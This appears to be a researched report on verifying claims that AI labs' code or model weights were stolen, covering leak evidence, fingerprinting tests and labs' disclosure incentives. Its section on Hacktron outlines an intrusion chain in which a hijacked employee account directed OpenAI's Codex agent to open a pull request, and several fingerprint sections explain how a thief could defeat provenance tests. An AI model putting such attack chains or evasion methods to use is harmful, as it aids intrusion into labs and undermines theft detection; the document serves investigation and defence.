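Software that a lab has already released sometimes contains the identifier of the private commit it was built from. A seller who can supply a commit with that identifier almost certainly has the real code, because there is no publicly known way to write different code with the same identifier. A developer's cryptographic signature on a commit is similarly hard to forge, unless the forger has stolen the developer's signing key.

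Internal names, such as project codenames, server addresses and usernames, look persuasive but are very easy to fake. A claimant can find real ones in job adverts, conference talks, public code and earlier leaks, and can use a language model to invent more in the same style. A correct name that had never been public is much better evidence, but it may take an employee to recognise it.

Programmers often leave passwords and keys in code by accident. Anyone can make up a realistic-looking key and have AI write code around it, but that key won't open the lab's systems. A key that does open them is about the best evidence a code sample can contain, though the seller may have got it from credential-stealing malware on an employee's laptop and invented the rest of the code.

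Outsiders shouldn't try the key, because using someone else's key is an intrusion and, in most countries, a crime. But they may be able to see how the lab reacts. After a May 2026 break-in, the code-hosting company GitHub replaced its most important secrets within about a day. A careful company might do the same after a false alarm, so replacing secrets is only weak evidence of a break-in if the company says nothing else.

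If code posted in May describes an unusual feature that the lab first releases in August, whoever posted it probably had private information. To use this test, an outsider has to be able to show that the sample hasn't changed since May. One way is to immediately publish the file's checksum, a short string calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them.

The feature also has to be specific, since anyone could predict that a lab will release a larger model. Matches with products already on sale are weak evidence, because a forger can copy names and text from the software.

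A company can plant markers in its code, such as a fake password that raises an alarm when somebody tries it, or a slightly different comment in each department's copy. A forger can't include a marker he doesn't know about, so finding one in the claimant's files is strong evidence to the lab that the code is real. Outsiders must take the lab's word for it unless the lab described the marker to somebody independent beforehand. A missing marker is only weak evidence of a fake, because a real thief can remove markers, and AI makes it easy to reword an entire program without changing what it does.

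A buyer with enough computing power can also test the methods in the code. If a supposedly stolen training technique beats everything researchers have published, a forger would have had to make a real discovery to fake it. AI models sometimes make them, but anyone who had such a discovery could sell it honestly.

The GitHub break-in shows how much easier it is to check a claim when the owner of the code helps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that TeamPCP, the group that researchers had linked to the LiteLLM tampering, was offering GitHub's source code and about 4,000 private repositories (separate collections of code) at a starting price of $50,000. GitHub put the number closer to 3,800 but called the claim "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. The hackers' figure was about 5% too high, which is very accurate by the standards of forum sellers and would have been hard for a liar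 to guess.

Without GitHub's reply, an outsider would have had only a round number and a price. Readers were in roughly that position the same month, when a seller offered what he described as Mistral AI's code.

### Claude Code and its counterfeits

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in one version of the package that customers download. Customers install Claude Code on their own computers, and it sends their requests to a Claude model on a server elsewhere. Because Anthropic had published the code itself, outsiders did not have to rely on a seller.

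The files were far better proof than a forum sample because they came from the company's own official package, and nobody had to trust a stranger's account of how he got them. Public package registries also list a checksum for each version, so anybody with a copy of the package could confirm that nobody had tampered with it.

The exposure proved that the source code of one Anthropic product had become public, but it didn't include Claude's weights. It involved no intrusion, so "stolen" was the wrong word. At 40 bytes per line, the code is about 20 megabytes, or one fifty-thousandth of a terabyte.

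The name made confusion likely because "Claude" can mean the model or the products built around it. Capitalizing "code" in a headline about "leaked Claude code" changes the meaning to a leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Criminals soon used the news to pass off malware as "leaked Claude". The real exposure made the fake more believable, since anyone who looked it up would find that Anthropic had lost control of some code. Comparing checksums would have revealed the difference without anyone opening the file. An outsider who must open a suspicious sample should use an isolated computer with no saved passwords.

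Genuine code from a public leak is also nearly useless as proof of a new theft. If, before March 2026, 60% of people who had really broken into Anthropic could have shown some private Claude Code source but only 1% of liars could, seeing it would have multiplied the odds of a real break-in by 60. After the leak, any liar could download the same code, so the likelihood ratio would have fallen to 1. It might well have fallen lower, because a seller who had really broken in would presumably show something the public didn't already have.

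A careful outsider would therefore first compare any new "Anthropic code" with the March files. The comparison should allow for some rewriting, because an AI model could quickly change the names and layout of half a million lines so that a simple text search would miss the match.

### Using Claude Mythos Preview

A live demonstration has a big advantage over a file because the person watching can choose what happens next, and the claimant has to respond on the spot. Hunt used the same idea on a small scale when he asked the JB Hi-Fi seller for his own record.

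In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users showed Bloomberg that they could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. The demonstration was better evidence than a screenshot of a chat window, but the group could still have faked it, for example by putting the name "Mythos" on a page that secretly passed questions to an ordinary model. The best protection is to set unannounced tasks on which the restricted model is known to do much better than public ones.

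The demonstration proved unauthorised access but not possession of the weights, because the screen looks the same whether someone is using a borrowed account or running a stolen copy.

The demonstration slightly raised the probability that the group had the weights, because it made it less likely that they had nothing. In an invented example, an outsider initially gives such a group a 1% chance of having the weights, a 19% chance of having only access, and an 80% chance of having neither. A convincing demonstration rules out the last possibility, which raises the chance of stolen weights from 1% to 5% and the chance of mere access from 19% to 95%.

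To show that they had the model, the group would have had to do something that a borrowed account doesn't allow. They could have run it on machines disconnected from the internet, with an expert present to check for hidden connections, or kept using it after Anthropic had cut off all access to its servers. Neither would be easy to arrange, since a model of this size needs a lot of specialised hardware. If the group had handed over a copy, researchers could have tested whether its weights matched the original.

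Screenshots that supposedly showed Anthropic's internal control panels circulated later, but nobody confirmed them. Bloomberg's earlier demonstration made them slightly more believable, because it showed that some outsiders had already got past a restriction. However, access to a model is different from access to a company's internal panels, and news of the model access would have given a forger the idea of faking the screenshots. The screenshots alone don't establish that anyone had access to the panels.

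### A pull request inside OpenAI

The strongest demonstration of 2026 came from Hacktron, a small security company. In September, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) described how three Hacktron researchers, cited here by their online handles, had reached OpenAI's private code in July.

The researchers started at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on software called Discourse. Discourse used an outdated component to read certain image files, so the researchers could run their own commands on the forum's server by uploading a malicious image. Visitors could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let the researchers use their control of the forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in, including some employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code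 on GitHub.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help build the attack. The whole process took less than 72 hours, according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026).

As proof, the researchers had the employee's Codex open a pull request, which is a proposal to change some code. According to 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese article based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, the change would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" (for "proof of concept") and links to the researchers' social media accounts to a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept the change.

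The pull request is unusually good proof because it was in OpenAI's own system. OpenAI could look up number 1186742 and see which account had opened it and when. The researchers could not have opened it without the access they claimed, and they didn't need to copy anything sensitive to prove they had that access.

The public, however, could not see the pull request, and Hacktron removed the link at OpenAI's request. To an outsider, a number in a blog post is no better evidence than a screenshot. The claim was convincing because OpenAI fixed the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and later paid a $6,500 reward.

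In a comment included in Hacktron's post, OpenAI objected that its reward programme excluded testing of the forum and that the payment covered only the flaw on its own side. OpenAI would be unlikely to dispute which part of the finding it had paid for if the finding were a hoax. In November OpenAI went further and announced that it would work with Hacktron to test its connections to outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026).

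The intrusion is confirmed, and the pull request also supports a broader claim about what the researchers could have read. OpenAI keeps the code for many projects in one large repository, or monorepo. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, as Plumb explained, so an account that can read one part can normally read the rest. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) repeated the *Journal*'s report that the monorepo held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

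It is less clear how much the researchers read. According to Plumb, they stopped before reading any source code. 张 wrote that they read files in the repository through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might come across sensitive material. Both versions could be true if the files were documentation, since Codex presumably had to open the file it was going to edit. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of code changes and of information about the repository. This matches the researchers' account on the main point, that nobody on their team copied the code in bulk.

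Nothing in the demonstration suggests that they could reach the weights. 张 reports that the *Journal*'s sources said the repository did not contain the weights. Those sources were anonymous, but their statement is easy to believe because storing terabytes of weights in a code repository would be very odd.

Some details changed as the story spread. Deutscher dated the attack to June, but Hacktron's hour-by-hour timeline put it on 25 July. The mistake could matter a great deal to someone trying to match the intrusion to a later forum listing, though it doesn't cast doubt on the attack itself.

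Hacktron behaved responsibly, opening one pull request and then leaving, so it proved less than a thief might have. A criminal with the same access would have had a reason to keep going and could later have posted thousands of private files. Hacktron's proof also can't show whether anyone else had found the same route before July. Only OpenAI's records could help with that, and only if they go back far enough.

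The case weakens one common reason for dismissing a claim, which is that the claimant seems too obscure to have done it. In 2014 Nixon told Dark Reading that people who posted fake dumps would have carried out real breaches if they'd had the skills. Those skills are now easier to acquire. Hacktron's chief technology officer described his team to the *Journal* as three ordinary people with subscriptions to Claude and Codex.

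## Testing whether a suspect model is the stolen one

A leaked model is easier to check than leaked code, because outsiders can run it. If it behaves exactly like the lab's own service, it is probably the lab's model. Comparing behavior also helps when a rival releases a suspiciously similar model, though someone may have retrained or compressed it first. Researchers have therefore looked for model fingerprints, measurable traits of a model's weights or outputs that help show whether two models share an origin.

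### Leaks that anyone could run

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022 its image model leaked, and users quickly compared the leaked file with the paid service. An image generator starts from random noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. Two copies of a model given the same request, seed and settings should produce almost the same picture, while an unrelated model would produce a different one.

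*NovelAI Tutorial*, by the anonymous user aiamiauthor (2022), reports that the leaked full model's pictures matched the service's under one method of generating them. Under another method, the pictures didn't match until users corrected a noise setting, and small variations remained even then. Different graphics cards also gave slightly different results. A mismatch can therefore come from the wrong settings, but close matches on several seeds are very hard to explain without the real weights. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), later confirmed the leak in a takedown notice to GitHub, which complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code".

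When Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, there was no public LLaMA service to compare the leaked copy with. According to CyberScoop, a download link appeared on the forum 4chan, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. But the researchers Meta had approved already had genuine copies, so they could have checked whether the leaked files were genuine by comparing checksums. Several computer scientists confirmed the leak, according to ZME Science's *Facebook's GPT rival was leaked. Of course it made it to 4chan*, and Meta didn't deny it.

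### Comparing answers that vary at random

Language models are harder to compare because a service normally picks each word partly at random. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester has to compare two collections of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this with a few hundred short answers from each model.

Their test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then combines the average matches into a distance:

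distance = match within the lab's answers + match within the suspect's answers − 2 × match between the two

If both collections come from one model, answers match across the collections about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the lab's model agree at 20% of positions, two from the suspect also agree at 20%, and one from each agree at only 15%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.15, or 0.10. To see whether chance could explain that, the tester shuffles all the answers together and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large. If it is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the tester concludes that the models differ.

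With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked version of a model 77% of the time. Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight less precisely to save space. The test detected fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap from Llama 3 8B to its close relative Llama 3.1 8B only 76% of the time.

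The test detects differences between models, so a theft investigator, who wants to know whether two models are the same, has to interpret these figures in reverse. At a 5% threshold, an exact copy passes 95% of the time and a close relative passes 24% of the time, so a pass raises the odds that the suspect is an exact copy rather than a close relative by a factor of only about four. A pass is very strong evidence that the suspect is an exact copy rather than an unrelated model. A fail is barely evidence against a claim that somebody stole the model and then compressed it, because typically 77% of altered copies fail, as do practically all unrelated models.

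Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed detectably from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests that a large distance is poor evidence of separate origins.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one reseller's supposed GPT-5 on two sets of questions, and a separate fingerprinting tool gave consistent results. The paper also warns that a pass covers only the questions tested. A reseller could serve the real model for some requests and a cheaper one for others.

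A leaked file is better to test than a suspicious website because a tester can run it offline and be sure that nobody is forwarding the questions to the lab. Comparing its answers with those from the lab's service may still be misleading if the service adds hidden instructions or filters, or if the lab has since replaced the model.

### Looking for a shared ancestor in the weights

Retraining a stolen model changes its answers but usually leaves much of the arrangement of its weights intact. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Two models that start from different numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if their developers use the same data.

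*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that checks whether the units in two models are in the same order. Each layer of a model has thousands of units, each with its own list of weights. The test pairs the units in one model with those in the other to get the best overall match. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 will usually pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the order will be random. Even with only 20 units, the chance of a random order matching perfectly is about one in 2.4 billion billion.

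The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (h³ − h)

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. A perfect match gives an r of 1, and a random order gives about 0. The test converts r into a p-value for each layer and then combines the p-values across layers.

The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. For the 69 related pairs, the p-values were negligible, some too small for the computer to represent (below 10^-307). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta had used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. Unlike most other fingerprints, this one guarantees that the false-positive rate for unrelated models equals the threshold the tester picks, provided that the developer of one of the two models trained it in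 a standard way.

A thief can easily defeat this version by reordering the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but means the positions no longer line up. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around two sets of weights that a thief would have to reorder together. It pairs the units separately using each set, then checks whether the two pairings agree. This test lacks the mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread much as true p-values would be. It still recognised a relative of Llama 2 when the researchers retrained any one of 32 layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and could identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

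Both tests require the weights of both models, so a lab can run them on any rival model whose weights are free to download, but an outsider who has only the rival's weights can't.

Shared ancestry also leaves many questions unanswered, as in the case of the model called miqu. Before Mistral AI acknowledged the leak, users ran tests and speculated about where the model came from. Some suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On 31 January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. Mistral had made the original model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

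Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small to represent, despite the compression. The same comparison between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.57, as expected for unrelated weights. But anyone could download Llama 2, so the result would have been the same if a hobbyist had made miqu. Connecting miqu to Mistral required either Mistral's private weights or a statement from Mensch.

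Without access to the weights, investigators can still compare two models' answers, but Zhu and colleagues found this unreliable. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2, yet by a standard measure its outputs were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were.

### Traces of the training order

If a rival sells only access to its model, outsiders can't inspect the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test such a model using the order of the original developer's training data. Models memorise text seen late in training slightly better than text seen earlier. Developers normally shuffle the data, so an unrelated model should predict text from late in that order no better than text from early in it.

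The tester measures the probability that the suspect model gives to each text in a large sample of training texts, then computes the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the texts appeared in training. Some texts are more predictable than others, which adds a lot of noise. Dividing each probability by an unrelated model's probability for the same text removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

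The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 texts give a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to be useful. A million texts give a p-value of about 10^-23.

The researchers tested 41 models that other people had made from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, by fine-tuning them or averaging several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that retraining had badly damaged, so a thief who escaped the test that way would have lost much of the model's quality. Heavy further training weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily remove it. After 2.3 trillion more tokens, one OLMo model still gave a p-value below 10^-4, but the test used 256 million tokens of queries. The test also showed that a popular Pythia model had almost certainly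 learned from a different version of the data than its documentation stated.

If a suspect publishes text but doesn't let anyone query the model, the test becomes much harder. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another can work with a few hundred, but the lab must retrain several copies of the last part of its own model. Fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data can also defeat this second version.

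Only the lab has the full record of its training order, so outsiders must rely on the lab to run the test honestly. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a lab could disclose the order of one harmless part of its training data, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let others repeat the calculation.

### A signature in the probabilities

The scores a model computes just before choosing its next token contain a different kind of trace, described in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). Nearly all language models scale their last internal result to a fixed length, which puts every result on the surface of a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and every set of scores the model produces lies on that ellipse.

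The scores are W(γx + β), where x has length 1 and W, γ and β are fixed numbers from the end of the model. To test an output, the tester solves for x and checks whether its length is 1. The tester needs W, γ, β and the probabilities of all the candidate tokens at a single step, but not the prompt or the model's other weights.

In a trial with four open models, the true source was always several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than the other models were. The test also distinguished a finished model from the last version saved before it. The paper doesn't derive a false-positive rate from these results, and four models is a small sample, but an accidental match looks extremely unlikely.

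Someone without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a toy model with an internal width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096, which is common in fairly small models, would take about 69 billion times as long. The researchers know of no faster method, though they can't rule one out.

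This could be a good test of someone who claims to have an unreleased model. The lab sends him a new prompt, and he returns the full set of probabilities. If they lie on the ellipse, they came from the lab's model. He may still not have the weights, because some services let customers obtain these probabilities. If no customer can get them, he almost certainly has either the weights or access from inside the lab.

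The signature's precision makes it hard to forge but also easy to lose. Any retraining or compression that changes the final layer gives the model a new ellipse. Fine-tuning that leaves that layer alone should preserve the signature, but a thief who knew about the test could remove it with a small change to the layer.

### Fingerprints that a lab plants

A lab can also train a secret into its model, typically an odd question that only that model answers in a particular way. Anyone who can query the suspect model can then ask it the question. The lab has to train the secret in before the theft, and it helps if a trusted third party holds the secret.

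Studies from 2026 disagree about how well planted secrets, or fingerprints, survive changes to a model. *KinGuard* found that two passes of fine-tuning, on at most 52,000 examples, erased one existing kind, Chain&Hash. Merging the marked model with another one quickly erased both Chain&Hash and a second kind. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reported that most of its own fingerprints survived similar fine-tuning almost perfectly and still worked after compression. *SIF* studied models that read images as well as text. In one of them, 89% of fingerprints still worked after compression to eight bits per weight, but only 49% did after compression to four.

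Each of these papers proposes a new method and finds that it performs well, so an outsider should probably expect somewhat worse results against a thief who knows the method. The same caution applies to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which compared fingerprints that models have without anyone planting them. Two weight-based methods lost much of their signal on some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method scored almost perfectly on all of them.

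A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a model was not stolen. If fine-tuning erases a planted fingerprint half the time, failing to find it only halves the odds of theft.

### A small error rate and 780 pairs

False positives become a serious problem when people search many models for copies. Suppose an analyst compares every pair among 40 public models, 780 pairs in total, and only one pair is related. The test catches 95% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. The table compares this search with the same test on the 210 pairs that Zhu and colleagues used, a third of which were related.

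| | 210 research pairs | 780 screened pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that are related | 69 | 1 |
| Related pairs flagged, on average | 65.6 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated pairs flagged, on average | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Chance that a flagged pair is related | 98% | 11% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but true copies are much rarer in a search than in a paper's evaluation. As a result, nine out of ten matches found in a search can be false, even when the method looks excellent in a paper. If the analyst publishes only the most striking match, readers may never learn about the other 779 comparisons.

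Real data shows the same thing on a small scale. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them with four tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 results had a p-value of 0.027, low enough to count as a match at the usual 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 780 comparisons, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.00006, and the analyst would expect only 0.05 false alarms in the whole search. A p-value of 10^-307 is far below that threshold. But the correction requires knowing the test's false-positive rate, and for many fingerprints nobody has measured it.

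### Pangu and Qwen

That was a central weakness of the best-known accusation based on a fingerprint. On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download. A few days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), arguing that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying an ordinary model's layers to build a larger model with many specialised parts, then training the larger model further.

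The fingerprint comes from the four tables of weights in each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another. The method calculates the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. This gives four lists per model, with one number per layer. The method then rescales each list so that only the pattern across layers matters, and correlates it with the matching list from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

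Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), Huawei's research lab denied having made Pangu by training somebody else's model further, and said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Training on different chips doesn't rule out starting from another company's model, but the denial was specific enough that proof of copying would have been very embarrassing for Huawei.

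There are good technical reasons to doubt the fingerprint. According to the paper, models within the Qwen family, which share training methods and equipment, had correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. If similar training alone can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is only slightly above what it might produce. Each list also has only a few dozen numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike. Any two lists that rise smoothly from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly, whatever their origin.

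Yoon and colleagues checked their method on several models with known parents and found close matches. This shows that the method can detect related models, but not how often it wrongly matches unrelated ones. Twelve models make only 66 pairs. Even if all 66 had been unrelated and none had scored above 0.9, the true false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 4.5%.

The disagreement is largely about why the fingerprint appears durable. Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as were used in Llemma's further training. The accusers concluded that their fingerprint can survive that much training. Another explanation is that training pushes many models of similar design towards the same pattern, which would make the pattern weak evidence of ancestry. Testing the fingerprint on a large set of models with known histories could distinguish between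 the two explanations.

The accusers also cited Huawei's published code, which contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei replied that some basic components drew on open-source code and that it followed the licences (Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The copyright line raises the odds of copied weights only a little, because companies routinely reuse open code and a copied program file can accompany weights trained from scratch.

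The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but the group was practically anonymous, so the removal is hard to interpret. The fingerprint was a good reason to investigate, but it is far from proof. Both models are public, so a test like the reordering-resistant one by Zhu and colleagues would be a better way to settle the question. Even a clear match would not be evidence of an intrusion, because Alibaba had already released Qwen's weights publicly.

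### Copied weights or copied answers

Shared mistakes can be more revealing than a high correlation. In May 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could read images. Social media users noticed that its structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, though some variable names had been changed. Llama3-V also used the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols the Chinese team had invented (TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024)).

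The most striking evidence that Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM came from ancient characters on bamboo strips more than 2,000 years old. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning and labelling the characters and had never published the results, yet Llama3-V could read them too. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* reports that Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, told Xinhua that the two models also made the same errors. Two good models may well agree on correct answers, but there are many ways to misread an ancient character, so matching errors suggest a common source.

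The two students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. That admission does not cover the weights. MiniCPM was public, so somebody could in principle have shown it pictures of the strips and trained a new model on its answers, including its mistakes. The matching code and tokenizer make direct copying much more likely, but the shared errors alone would not rule out this kind of distillation.

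Tests on weights are better at telling copying from distillation. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent because it starts from its own random numbers, so a clear match in the weights points to copying. The ellipse test also separates the two, since a distilled model has its own final layer. The training-order test is less clear-cut because text written by a model carries faint traces of that model's training order, and a new model trained on enough of that text might inherit some of them.

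None of this helps if a thief privately distils a stolen model, because a weight test would correctly find no copied weights in the new one. Since distillation leaves little trace in the weights, accusations of it rest heavily on other evidence, such as records of who sent questions to the original model.

A thief can avoid all of these tests by keeping the model private. Each test requires files, probabilities or a large amount of text from the suspect model, and a government agency running stolen weights on its own machines may release none of these. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has stolen a lab's weights, and that one thief in 20 would release the model publicly within a year. If a year passes and a perfect search of public models finds no match, the estimate should fall only to 1.9%.

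## What a lab's denial, confirmation or silence is worth

If a thief keeps a stolen model private, the lab's records may be the only evidence of the theft. The lab can check who logged in, what they opened and how much data left its network. Outsiders see only what the lab decides to tell them, so they have to ask how likely the lab would be to say the same thing if the claim were true.

### Reasons to say little

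A lab's most obvious reason to play down a theft is that customers might leave. When US regulators penalised four technology companies in 2024 for misleading statements about intrusions, they stressed this motive, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. All four companies had large private and government customers, and news of a breach would have made it harder to keep them. AI labs are in a similar position, because they ask businesses to trust them with confidential documents and code.

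Lawsuits follow almost every data breach in the United States, according to *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018). Admitting a breach publicly may also bring in regulators. A company that stays silent avoids both if nobody finds out, but its silence can count against it later. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Facing Two New Class Actions Over Customer Data Breach* (2025) reports on a lawsuit that accuses the software company Oracle and some of its customers of having "chosen a strategy of silence" over a series of breaches.

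Bad news can also lower the price a company gets for its shares, and executives who own shares have a personal interest in when it comes out. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the news when state law clearly required them to report it.

A lab can also have a legitimate reason to stay silent. Police may want it to keep quiet while they investigate, although Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of the 47 withheld attacks in their first study. The lab may also not know what happened, so its first statement can be wrong even if it is honest. In about half of the Dutch ransomware cases described earlier, researchers could not tell even with hindsight whether the intruder had copied any data.

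Labs sometimes disclose bad news themselves. The law may require it, customers may need to change their passwords, or a reporter may be about to publish the story. A lab may also want to blame a rival.

### Why silence doesn't give the secret away

In the early 1980s the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why hiding bad news ought to fail. Suppose everybody knows that five labs have each had a break-in and that the losses were $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 million, but investors don't know which lab lost what. The labs may stay quiet but can't lie.

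If all five say nothing, investors assume that each lost the average, $30 million. The two labs with the smallest losses would look better if they published their figures, so they do. Investors now know that the other three lost $40 million on average, so the lab that lost $30 million publishes too. The lab that lost $40 million follows, because silence would now suggest a loss of $45 million. The last lab gains nothing by publishing, but everyone can work out its loss.

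The argument depends on investors knowing that every lab has something to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it breaks down when they don't know this. A company that is hiding an attack then looks the same as a company that has had none, and investors can't mark down every quiet company as if it had suffered the worst. In Dye's model, a company is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when its loss equals:

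chance that a silent company is hiding an attack × average loss in the hidden attacks

It discloses attacks that cost less than this threshold and hides the ones that cost more. If every loss from zero to some maximum is equally likely, the threshold has a simple formula:

t = (1 − √(1 − p²)) ÷ p

Here p is the chance investors assign to an attack before they hear anything, and t is the threshold as a share of the maximum loss.

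| Assumed chance of an attack | Largest loss the company discloses, as a share of the maximum | Share of attacks it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 90% | 63% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | None |

The bottom row is Grossman and Milgrom's result. In the top row, where attacks seem unlikely, the company can hide nearly all of them and lose very little. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon showed in 1988 that companies disclose more as investors become more suspicious. A forum post that people take seriously may therefore push a lab to admit something it would otherwise have kept secret.

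In Dye's simplified model, nobody else can discover the attack, the company never lies, and its managers care only about today's share price. But the basic point probably still applies to AI labs. Outsiders rarely know whether a lab has had an intrusion, so they can't infer much from its silence.

### Attacks that companies kept to themselves

Amir and colleagues tested the theory on 276 cyberattacks against 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases the company had known about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it when somebody else revealed it. The researchers classed the other 86 as immaterial.

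Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack itself, and by 3.56% when outsiders exposed an attack the company had withheld. If the company had stayed quiet for at least 14 days, the fall was 4.83%. The researchers concluded that companies tend to announce mild attacks and hide severe ones, as Dye's model predicts.

They also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before a company speaks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, their average, 0.72%, is half the threshold, so the threshold is 1.44%. Dividing that by the average hidden loss, 3.56%, gives 40%. A company apparently disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that it was hiding one.

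That figure depends on some shaky assumptions. Part of the 3.56% fall may be punishment for the concealment, in which case the attacks themselves did less damage and the true figure is above 40%. The hidden attacks that came to light may also be worse than those that never did, because outsiders are more likely to notice severe attacks. The study is good evidence that companies hide some serious attacks, but weaker evidence that they hide serious attacks more often than mild ones.

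Withholding was more common at companies with weak governance and few stock analysts following them, and less common in high-tech industries. This gives mixed guidance about AI labs, which are high-tech but often privately owned, with no stock analysts following them.

### Phrases that sound like denials

Companies seldom lie outright about an intrusion, because the truth may come out. It is safer to make a true statement that covers less than a hurried reader will assume. Readers can judge such a statement by asking which thefts could have happened without making it false.

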